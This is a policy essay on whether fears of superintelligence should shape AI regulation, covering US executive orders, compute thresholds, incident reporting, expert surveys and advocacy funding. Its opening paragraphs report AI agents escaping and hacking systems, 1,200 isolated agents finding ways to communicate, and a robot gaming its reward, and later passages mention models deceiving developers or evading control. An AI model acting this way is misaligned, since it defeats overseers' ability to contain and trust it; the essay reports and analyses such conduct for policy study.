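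Gebru and Bender objected to calling such models "rogue". They argued that the real cause of the summer's hacking incidents was poor security, and that the word shifts blame from the maker to the product. Their point about blame is fair, and California made a similar argument in November when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company should have foreseen it. But although poor security explains how the agents got out, it doesn't explain why they tried. The cleaning robot's designers were also at fault, because they chose a reward that the robot could earn by closing its eyes.

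In 2016 Andrew Moore advised developers to list the bad outcomes they could think of and test for each. Developers who did this before the July test might well have listed an agent that cheats, but would have been less likely to list 1,200 isolated agents finding a way to talk to one another.

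## Would the right policies have been the same either way?

The White House was right in 2016 that governments should take many of the same steps whether or not superintelligent AI is a real danger. But the danger still matters for policy, because a government that takes it seriously has reason to act sooner, spend more and make its rules compulsory. On a few questions, such as whether companies may publish their most powerful models, taking the danger seriously and dismissing it lead to opposite policies.

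### The argument and the case for it

The National Science and Technology Council's argument has three premises.

1. If fears of superintelligence are justified, there is a set of policies that the government should adopt in the near to medium term.
2. If the fears are not justified, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies.
3. Officials do not need to settle a question that makes no difference to what they should do.

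The conclusion is that these fears should not drive current policy.

Some simple algebra supports the third premise. Let *p* be the probability that the fears are justified. The expected value of a policy is then:

*p* × (its value if the fears are justified) + (1 − *p*) × (its value if they are not)

A policy that beats every alternative in both cases has the highest total for any *p*, so officials could adopt it without arguing over whether *p* is 1% or 50%. If different policies are best in the two cases, the best choice depends on *p*. The argument therefore relies on the first two premises.

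There is a good case that the right policies would have been the same whether or not the fears of catastrophe were justified. A hospital needs secure computers whether the intruder is a criminal or an AI system that has escaped its developer. Engineers who test a model thoroughly may find racial bias as well as a tendency to deceive users. A government that employs people who understand AI will buy better software and notice sooner if something is going badly wrong. Even people who feared catastrophe asked for much the same things in 2016. Bostrom and Soares, for example, wanted research and advised against broad regulation.

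Later work has produced longer lists of shared policies. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, a report for European policymakers, identifies twenty options that should work well in five futures. In one of these a few companies dominate AI, and in another the United States and China race each other. The centre chose the options because they suit all five futures, so its list shows that shared policies exist but not that they would be enough in the worst case.

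### Where the common ground ends

In 2018, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute proposed reconciling "presentists", who cared most about existing AI, with "futurists", who cared most about radically more powerful systems. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge made a similar case in 2019. In a passage quoted in Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), they pointed out that decisions about a technology now can heavily constrain later ones. This supports working on present problems, but it also means that officials should think about distant ones while they still have a choice.

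Prunkl and Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" caused confusion because they combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are and how large. They gave the White House report as an example of equating long-term concerns with concerns about general AI.

Their distinction reveals a gap in the council's argument. The council compared the milder risks of existing AI with the speculative risks of superintelligence. It left out systems that fall far short of superintelligence but could still help someone kill thousands of people. Many of the rules governments wrote from 2023 onward concern such systems.

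The best-known recent argument similar to the council's is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and people to stay in control of it. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which a system does disastrous harm by pursuing the wrong goal, a "speculative" risk because nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero.

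Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever happens. They sort the policies for this into four groups. Three consist of "no regret" policies, which would help whatever AI turns out to be. These include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

The fourth group is a problem for the council's argument. It includes promoting competition and open models, which would stop a few firms from gaining too much power but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Licences and bans on open models might help to contain a superintelligence, but they would leave everyone dependent on a handful of firms, and a flaw in one firm's model could then affect thousands of products. Narayanan and Kapoor call this tension "inescapable". They agree with the council that fears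 of superintelligence should not drive policy, but disagree that the right policies are almost the same either way.

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within about ten years, sees less of a conflict. Its researchers write in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that they do not want to ban open models while leaving companies alone. They think limits on large companies, or treaties between countries, would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control of AI. They describe Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies".

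Members of both camps later wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025). It grew out of a workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and found none. They agreed that governments should require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should examine models during and after training, and that existing AI should not control critical systems on its own.

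But the signatories expected the near term to last for some years. They all thought that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029, and that if it came within a decade, it would not be a normal technology. By late 2026, one of them, Eli Lifland, had come to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If he is right, both camps may want the same policies only for a short time.

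### Two executive orders

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and President Trump's of June 2026 allow a rough test of the council's claim, because Trump's administration opposed heavy regulation and did not share the Biden administration's stated concern about existential risk. Biden's order, in the Federal Register (2023), covered large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Trump revoked Biden's order more than a year before issuing his own.

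| | 2023 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | At first, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those that the director of the National Security Agency designates for their cyber abilities |
| Abilities of concern in tests | Biological weapons, hacking, influencing events, self-replication | Hacking |
| What companies do | Must report their training plans, security measures and test results | May give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
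| Power to block a release | None | None, and the order rules out compulsory licences |

The White House's 2026 order suggests that hacking is reason enough for a government to want AI models tested before release. Criminals already hack banks and hospitals, so officials don't need a theory of superintelligence to worry about a model that finds security flaws. A government that does not fear losing control of AI has much less reason to test whether a model can copy itself to other computers.

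Biological weapons fall between the two. Trump's 2025 Action Plan also called for tests of whether models could help people make these weapons, so a government can fear a catastrophe without considering superintelligence. The comparison is weaker, however, because models were far better at hacking in 2026 than in 2023, which gave even a reluctant administration a reason to test them.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they describe a measure as more extreme if it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, puts the burden on people who did not directly cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

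Biden's order did all three to some extent. It anticipated harms, placed duties on developers instead of attackers, and relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Its duties were light, because a company could report a worrying test result and release the model anyway. The EU's AI Act has a firmer basis, since elected legislators passed it, and it requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce the risks they find.

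### Compute thresholds

The 2023 order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Probably no model had reached that threshold at the time. The order also required companies to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach the training threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or just under twelve days.

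A government worried only about everyday harms would be unlikely to choose compute as its measure. A program that unfairly refuses people mortgages may need so little compute that it runs on a laptop. Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination therefore defines its scope by the decisions an AI system helps to make, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Compute is more useful as a rough sign that a model may have dangerous abilities nobody has yet discovered.

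For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations. Officials presumably did this because a specialised model could help someone design a pathogen without being very large. The EU's threshold for general-purpose models is a tenth of the American one.

Rivalry with China could have justified part of the American scheme without any fear of catastrophe. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for hacking. Such rules would have suited NSCAI. But the rivalry does not explain why American companies had to report on their own models.

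Compute thresholds also become less useful over time. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of training, so developers can reach a given ability level with less compute. Officials then have to lower the threshold and cover more companies, or accept that some dangerous models will fall below it.

### Stolen models and reported accidents

The protection of model weights seems to fit the council's argument well. Weights are valuable trade secrets, so a government that cared only about trade would also want them kept secure. The earlier order required companies to report who possessed a powerful model's weights and how the companies were protecting them. The 2026 order made it American policy to protect the country's intellectual property from theft by adversaries.

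"AI as Normal Technology" might support less security against model theft than someone who fears superintelligence would want. A company has an incentive to spend up to what a theft would cost it. If thieves could use the model to attack a power grid, most of the damage would fall on other people, so the company's incentive would be too weak. The two views also conflict completely over whether a developer should publish its model's weights. Someone who fears superintelligence may object that nobody can reverse the release, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect more competition and more researchers able to study the model.

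Incident reporting best supports the council, which recommended a version of it in 2016. The council noted that airlines share data on accidents and other safety incidents, while the car industry had no comparable system. The lack of data on near misses made self-driving cars harder to test. In Recommendation 7, the council asked the Transportation Department to work with industry on sharing more data. Both camps in the later debate also favour incident reporting for AI.

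The definition of an incident still depends on what officials fear. Officials worried about car crashes will ask for reports of injuries and near misses, while those worried about losing control of AI will also want to know when a model deceives its developer, even if nobody is hurt. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report some deception of this kind, generally within 15 days. New York followed in December 2025 with a law that gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

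California legislators probably would not have written their law if they had not been concerned about catastrophe. If a criminal used a chatbot to cheat 10,000 pensioners out of $5,000 each, the total loss would be $50 million, a twentieth of the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage. A legislature interested mainly in fraud or discrimination would have found the law almost useless, although it might have welcomed its whistleblower protections.

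### The same policies, but how soon and how much?

The council's argument combines the claim that the same kinds of policy are right either way with the claim that they are equally urgent and deserve the same money. The first claim is roughly true of security, incident reporting and some testing, but the second is much harder to defend.

People who agree on a type of policy can still disagree greatly about how much of it to have. Suppose a month of testing before release costs a company $50 million in lost sales. An official who thinks only of ordinary bugs might expect the tests to prevent $10 million of damage and decide not to require them. Another might see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the tests prevent a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected benefit of $1 billion. Both officials favour testing in principle, but only the second would make the company wait. These figures are invented,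 and real estimates of the probability vary enormously, so a government could not use this calculation to decide how much testing to require.

The council faced such a choice in 2016, when it endorsed research on long-term challenges without saying how much to spend on it. It wanted more federal money for AI in general, and quoted Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, as saying his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. An official who feared superintelligence might have agreed to a larger budget but would have cared much more about the share that went to safety.

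Timing matters especially for research. The council reported that major advances in computer science had often taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If safety methods take that long, work that began in 2016 would be ready in about 2031, and work that began in 2023 in about 2038. The delay could be decisive if general AI arrived in 2035, but would hardly matter if it arrived in 2060.

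Ordinary reasons have not been enough to get many of the shared policies adopted. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their May 2026 essay that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures both camps supported, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. They mostly blamed a political system in which too many people can block a decision. Greater fear might not have overcome that obstacle, and it can also lead governments to choose quick restrictions on companies over the slower work of protecting schools, hospitals and power grids.

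### The cost of each mistake

If the fears are right, a government that waits may have no chance to correct its mistake. Price, a philosopher who helped lead two Cambridge centres on AI and existential risk, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Price also describes the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold on its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

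The obvious objection is that anyone could then justify any rule by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities in the AI debate are far from tiny and come from leading scientists. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these numbers have no solid basis, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and no precise model of how one would happen. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

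The AI Futures Project compares this scepticism to that of some commentators in early March 2020, who thought a severe COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to act on. Its researchers argue that great uncertainty is no reason to behave as if a situation were safe. That is a fair argument for preparation, such as research and emergency planning, which costs money but restricts nobody's freedom. It is less persuasive for licences or bans, because a government owes the people it restricts a stronger justification.

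If the fears are wrong, the main harm from acting on them may be neglect of other problems. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, O'Shaughnessy (2023) warned that officials have limited time, money and political capital. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies that year applied only to models more powerful than any then available. They did little about the reliability or economic effects of products already coming to market. O'Shaughnessy also feared that licences would favour large firms over small ones, and that moving the debate into national security meetings would exclude civil rights groups and poorer countries.

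This evidence shows that officials concentrated on future models in one agreement, but not that they would otherwise have made rules for existing ones. Biden's order, which came six weeks after O'Shaughnessy's article, also covered privacy, civil rights and workers. The AI Futures Project estimated that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumbered those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. Concern about superintelligence had not crowded out other research, though it could more easily crowd out other issues in government, where ministers have limited time.

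Some of these mistakes are easier to reverse than others. Trump ended Biden's reporting rules by signing an order, and companies that had complied lost little more than staff time. A licensing system could last much longer, because firms that already held licences would have a reason to defend it. Governments unsure about superintelligence therefore have most reason to start with measures they can easily undo, such as reporting and testing, and with research that takes many years to produce results.

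## Why did official assessments change?

Official concern about catastrophic AI risk rose sharply in 2023, and in the United States much of it faded in 2025. The main possible explanations for these two changes are better AI, a shift in expert opinion, organised advocacy, new mandates and ordinary politics. Several of these may have contributed, so the order of events matters. An event can't have influenced a document published before it, and it probably didn't influence one published a few days later, because officials usually need weeks or months to draft and approve a document.

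### Better AI

Officials may simply have become more worried as they saw AI systems become more capable. If so, their assessments should have changed soon after major advances in every country where officials could use the new systems, and their concern should have kept growing as AI improved.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI describes GPT-3 |
| March 2021 | NSCAI submits its final report |
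| September 2021 | The British government mentions the risk from general AI in its National AI Strategy |
| June 2022 | Two senators introduce the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passes in December |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training more powerful models |
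| 29 March 2023 | A British white paper on regulating AI mentions existential risk only in passing |
| 1 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton explains why he has left Google |
| 23 May 2023 | The American research plan names existential risk from AGI |
| 24 May 2023 | The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discusses "existential threats" with AI companies |
| 30 May 2023 | Researchers and company heads sign a statement on extinction risk |
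| 7 June 2023 | Britain announces an AI safety summit |

GPT-3 made little difference to official assessments. NSCAI's commissioners cited it, yet their draft report still put breakthroughs in general AI decades away. The timing of the change fits the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 much better. The American research plan named existential risk ten weeks after GPT-4 appeared. The public's exposure to the technology may have mattered more than its capabilities. At first, only developers approved by OpenAI could use GPT-3, while anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT.

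This explanation cannot account for two earlier documents. In its 2021 strategy, the British government said it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously. The senators behind the American law on catastrophic risks introduced their bill five months before ChatGPT was released. The British passage was short and the American bill covered many hazards besides AI, but there was clearly some concern in both governments before ChatGPT.

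Better AI also doesn't explain why the US government stopped naming existential risk in 2025, since models continued to improve that year. It better explains what happened in 2026. That spring the White House considered requiring government testing and approval before companies released a model, according to press reports cited by Encode, an advocacy group. The president's economic adviser compared the idea to approving a new drug. Officials were meeting companies at the time about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The order that followed in June made early access voluntary, but an administration that disliked regulating AI had still reacted to a danger it could see.

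### Did experts change their minds?

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, so officials could hardly dismiss them as outsiders. Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Bengio signed the letter asking for a pause. That August he wrote that he now expected human-level AI within 5 to 20 years, having once thought it would take several decades or even a century. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, continued to reject such fears.

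The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023, which called for the world to treat the "risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, list the heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of professors among the signatories. The statement contained no probability or policy proposal, so people who agreed on little else could sign it.

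The statement cannot have caused the American research plan, which came out a week earlier. Many of the signatories had also held their views for years. In 2016, Nick Bostrom had told the White House that Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis and others who later signed were worried about AI. The 2023 statement was new because they expressed that worry together and in public, alongside Hinton and Bengio.

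Surveys show whether ordinary researchers changed their views too. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish at major AI conferences several times over the years, using nearly the same questions. In one question, respondents imagine that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Another team used the same five outcomes in a 2019 survey.

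| Year | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2019 | 524 | 20% | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

Researchers' typical estimate of the risk barely moved while governments changed their language. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who ran the 2022 and 2023 surveys, found that the average answer fell from 14% to 9% between those years, and the share of researchers who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to separate questions that asked directly about extinction or permanent loss of power stayed roughly the same.

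Other opinions did change, at different times. The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, so most of the increase came before ChatGPT. Only 167 people answered this question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the 19-point rise between those surveys is larger than the roughly nine points that sampling error would explain.

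*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that researchers' combined forecast of when machines would have an even chance of outdoing workers at every task was 2061 in the first survey and 2060 in 2022, then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in 2023. Like Hinton and Bengio, ordinary researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner, but they did not come to think it was more likely to kill everyone.

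Experts had expressed such fears even earlier, in a survey that Müller and Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013. The respondents put the chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. In 2016, the White House cited the survey's estimates of when human-level AI would arrive, but its passage on superintelligence left out the result about harm.

These surveys have serious weaknesses. Most people who received one did not answer, and the researchers surveyed are experts on AI rather than forecasting. Small changes in wording can also greatly affect the answers. In another study, the public's estimates of extinction risk differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was put. Critics suspect that worried people answer more often, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had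 hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%. The funding came partly from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wants governments to take these risks seriously. AI Impacts replies that money for such work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please a funder.

Researchers give a very different impression when asked what one thing worries them most. In a mid-2024 survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment or control. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were all more common. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey, but the 4,260 answers it analysed were only 4.3% of the 99,516 invitations.

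The two results are compatible, because a researcher can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud, which is certain to happen. But O'Donovan and colleagues reasonably argue that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain people are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found that many skilled researchers knew little about basic ideas in AI safety, which is another reason to treat such estimates with caution.

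It is also unclear whether the arguments for catastrophic risk had become stronger by 2023. The philosophy paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the claim that capable machines will tend to seek power, and concludes that recent versions do not justify the attention governments have paid to it. Most of the experiments in which language models deceived people or resisted oversight came after 2023. If officials responded to experts that spring, they were probably influenced more by the experts' reputations and predictions that advanced AI would arrive sooner than by new evidence of harm.

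### Advocacy and money

Safety advocates had been trying to persuade governments for about a decade. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, began funding AI risk work on a large scale around 2016. Campos and Schiff put the total at $330 million by 2023. On this account, advocates spent years training specialists and building institutions, so when governments suddenly wanted advice, the people best placed to give it were already worried about catastrophe.

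Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*). The three senators leading work on AI legislation with the majority leader each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND more than $15 million that spring for research on AI and biological risks. Critics such as the computer scientist Deborah Raji feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy as a result.

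Horizon said it did not choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or send them to particular offices, though a 2022 document said the programme would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. RAND said funders could not influence its findings. Politico showed that these people were in a position to shape policy, but not that policy would have been different without them.

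The best evidence of direct influence concerns President Biden's executive order of October 2023. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrote that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had openly said RAND helped the White House draft the order. A RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz opposed the order and had a reason to exaggerate RAND's role, but RAND also acknowledged contributing.

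This explanation does not easily account for the baseline inquiries. Safety groups sent evidence to all three without changing their main conclusions. NSCAI is the most difficult case because Matheny, one of its commissioners, was also the founding director of CSET, a Georgetown think tank that had received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before its launch in 2019. Access and money were both present, yet the commission's final report hardly discussed general AI.

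Earlier lobbying in Britain had a similar outcome. In the mid-2010s, the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving and had begun to work on technological risks, came up with hundreds of policy ideas for the government. It later judged many of them premature because academics did not agree on what the problem was. It did get a chapter on existential risk into the chief scientist's annual report. Such advocacy can introduce officials to an idea long before anyone acts on it, which may be how general AI got into the 2021 strategy.

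Much of the advocacy also came after public interest in AI had grown. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found that several groups had formed in the months before October 2023, most of them linked to effective altruism, a movement around charitable giving. Campos and Schiff likewise describe funders moving money from technical research into policy after ChatGPT's release. These later efforts cannot explain why attention first rose, but they may have influenced how officials responded to it.

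The companies also had influence. O'Shaughnessy noted that Sunak began to talk about superintelligence after meeting the heads of AI companies, and the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in 2023 mirrored what OpenAI and others had lobbied for. Raji suspected that a licensing system would protect the largest firms from competition. But the companies did not all want the same rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress to require licences, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected that licensing looked like the government picking winners.

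### New mandates

Official assessments may have changed because governments began asking for work on AI's dangers. Governments at Bletchley commissioned the panel behind the International AI Safety Report to strengthen the study of frontier risk, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. Britain created an institute to test frontier models, and Congress ordered the assessment that RAND carried out. If these mandates explain the change, bodies whose mandates stayed the same should have written much the same things as before.

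Changes in mandate do not explain every change in the assessments. The American research plan had the same purpose in 2019 and 2023, but only the 2023 edition mentioned existential risk. The Lords chose their own subjects in both 2018 and 2024, but they left catastrophic risk undefined in 2018 and asked for compulsory tests in 2024. The mandate explanation fits the American state committees better, as they did not mention AI pursuing its own goals.

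A specialised mandate does not determine a report's conclusions either. All three editions of the international report concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. The new mandates explain why governments published much more on the subject, and in more detail, but not why politicians asked for such work in 2022 and 2023, since that decision is part of the change to be explained.

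### Politics

Sunak had political reasons to take up the subject. Britain had left the European Union and had few AI companies as large as America's, but it could bring governments together, as the Lords had proposed in 2018. An official letter published by the UK government calls Sunak the "driving force" behind the Bletchley summit. The letter concerns his later job as an adviser to Anthropic.

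As host, Britain also set the agenda. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* explains that it limited the meeting to the safety of the most capable foundation models, which made a declaration about catastrophic harm likely. A summit also gives officials a deadline, and Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* points out how much deadlines matter in bureaucracies. It also describes a polite but fundamental disagreement at Bletchley about what the danger was.

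Sunak's ambitions help to explain why Britain led and why so many documents appeared in November 2023. They don't explain why he thought people would attend a summit on this subject, when the idea might well have seemed eccentric a year earlier.

Rivalry with China explains the rise in concern poorly, because it was already strong in 2021, when NSCAI made it the main reason for hurrying. It explains the later retreat better. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones at much lower cost, and many in Washington took the release as a warning that the American lead was small.

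The next summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. The American vice president, JD Vance, said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* suggests changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition as possible reasons. The evidence is clearest for changes of government, because Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office rather than after a discovery that had made AI safer.

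British politics changed too, though less abruptly. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI was an existential threat. The New Statesman (2026) reported that he presented AI to the cabinet of Keir Starmer, who took office in July 2024, as a solution rather than a problem for government. Hassabis may have changed his emphasis because the new ministers wanted growth, or because they asked a different question.

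Advocates remained active during this retreat. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute helped hold a forum in the US Capitol for about 80 people, including two Democratic members of Congress. Participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could threaten global stability, and several noted that experts had come to expect AGI sooner, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). In the sixteen months after December 2024, the campaign group ControlAI persuaded 125 British MPs and members of the Lords to back a statement recognising the risk of extinction. Advocates won over individual politicians, but neither government returned to its 2023 position.

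### The same people, before and after

Another check is whether people who worked on the baseline reports later changed their views. Some of them should have if better AI changed minds, but they should have kept their views if the assessments changed because new people with different views took over the subject.

Eric Schmidt's stated position changed considerably. In 2021 he and Robert Work wrote that America must win the AI competition. At a *Wall Street Journal* event in May 2023, Schmidt called AI an existential risk, which he defined as a great many people "harmed or killed". In the usual terminology, that would be a catastrophe but not necessarily an extinction. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety.

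"Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that a race for superintelligence could end with one country dominating the rest or with everyone losing control of the technology. They expected rivals to sabotage any country that came close to winning, first by cyberattack and perhaps later by striking its data centres. They expected the fear of sabotage to deter countries from racing too hard, and called this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also opposed a Manhattan Project for AI, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended four months earlier.

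Schmidt still favoured competition, and the strategy also calls for the United States to make more of its own chips and use AI in its armed forces, much as NSCAI had. But he added the possibility that winning might itself be dangerous. Better AI could explain this addition, but so could the influence of Hendrycks, whose organisation had published the 2023 statement.

Eric Horvitz, another commissioner, told the BBC in 2015 that he did not think people would lose control of certain kinds of intelligent machine. In 2023 he signed the statement on extinction risk. The two positions don't strictly conflict, since someone can think a disaster unlikely and still want governments to prevent it, but his emphasis had changed.

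Matheny's views stayed much the same, but he gained more power to act on them. He had worked on existential risk before joining the commission, and afterwards led White House policy on technology and national security before moving to RAND in 2022, according to the OECD's *Jason Matheny*. Shahar Avin is a smaller British example. A peer quoted him in the 2018 Lords debate, and in August 2023 he and his colleagues called Britain "inadequately resilient" to the risks of AI in a briefing for the government (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023). Price, who had sent the White House a submission in 2016, said in 2023 that existential risk was being discussed in the White House and Downing Street.

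Ed Felten advised on the international safety report, but this is thin evidence of his own views, because an adviser may not share all the concerns in a report. In the 2026 debate on superintelligence, Lord Clement-Jones regretted that Britain had not settled the ethics of AI early, but he could have said so without fearing extinction.

Michael Wooldridge, who gave evidence to the 2018 Lords committee and advised the 2024 one, seems to have changed his view least. In February 2026 he warned in the *Guardian* that commercial pressure made a "Hindenburg-style disaster" a real risk, for example through a deadly software update for self-driving cars. He worried that companies were selling a technology they had not tested properly, and that the public would lose confidence in it. Wooldridge watched the same progress as Schmidt and drew a different conclusion, so progress alone does not determine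 what an informed person will think.

### What the dates can and cannot separate

The cause of the change is hardest to identify in the weeks after GPT-4's release. Between the British white paper of 29 March 2023 and Sunak's meeting on 24 May, the government went from mentioning existential risk in passing to discussing it with company heads. No company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in that time, but the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the companies' own lobbying all fell in or just before those eight weeks. These events, rather than a technical advance, appear to have changed the government's position. But officials had written most of the white paper before GPT-4 came out, and may have needed time to absorb what it could do.

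The causes were also linked. Hinton and Bengio both said that recent progress had changed their minds, so some of the experts' influence came from improvements in AI. Advocates then collected the experts' signatures. One of these advocates, the Center for AI Safety, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy a few months before. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that governments act when there is a visible problem, a ready proposal and a willing politician at the same time. In spring 2023, ChatGPT had made the problem visible, advocates had proposals ready and Sunak was willing to act. Dates alone cannot show how much each contributed, or whether two of them would have been enough.

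Better AI was not enough by itself to change official assessments. American state legislators could use ChatGPT too, but their committees still wrote nothing about AI escaping control. Paid staff inside government were not essential either, since China's 2024 framework named that danger even though no Horizon fellow worked for its standards committee. Chinese officials did, however, have contact with foreign scientists. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish newspapers before and after ChatGPT, found that academics led the debate on AI while politicians were relatively quiet. If that pattern was common, experts may have mattered more than the typical researcher's unchanged estimates suggest, because newspapers print the opinions of a few prominent people rather than the median of a survey.

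*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues instead that shared stories about what a technology will become shape which risks officials notice and where they spend money. This explanation fits the American reversal of 2025, when one administration replaced a story about dangerous machines with one about a race. It is less useful for predicting when a story will change, because almost any new policy can be described afterwards as the result of a new story.

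The reversal is the only change whose timing points mainly to one cause, a change of government. AI was still improving, forecasters were predicting that general AI would arrive sooner, and the advocates still had money.
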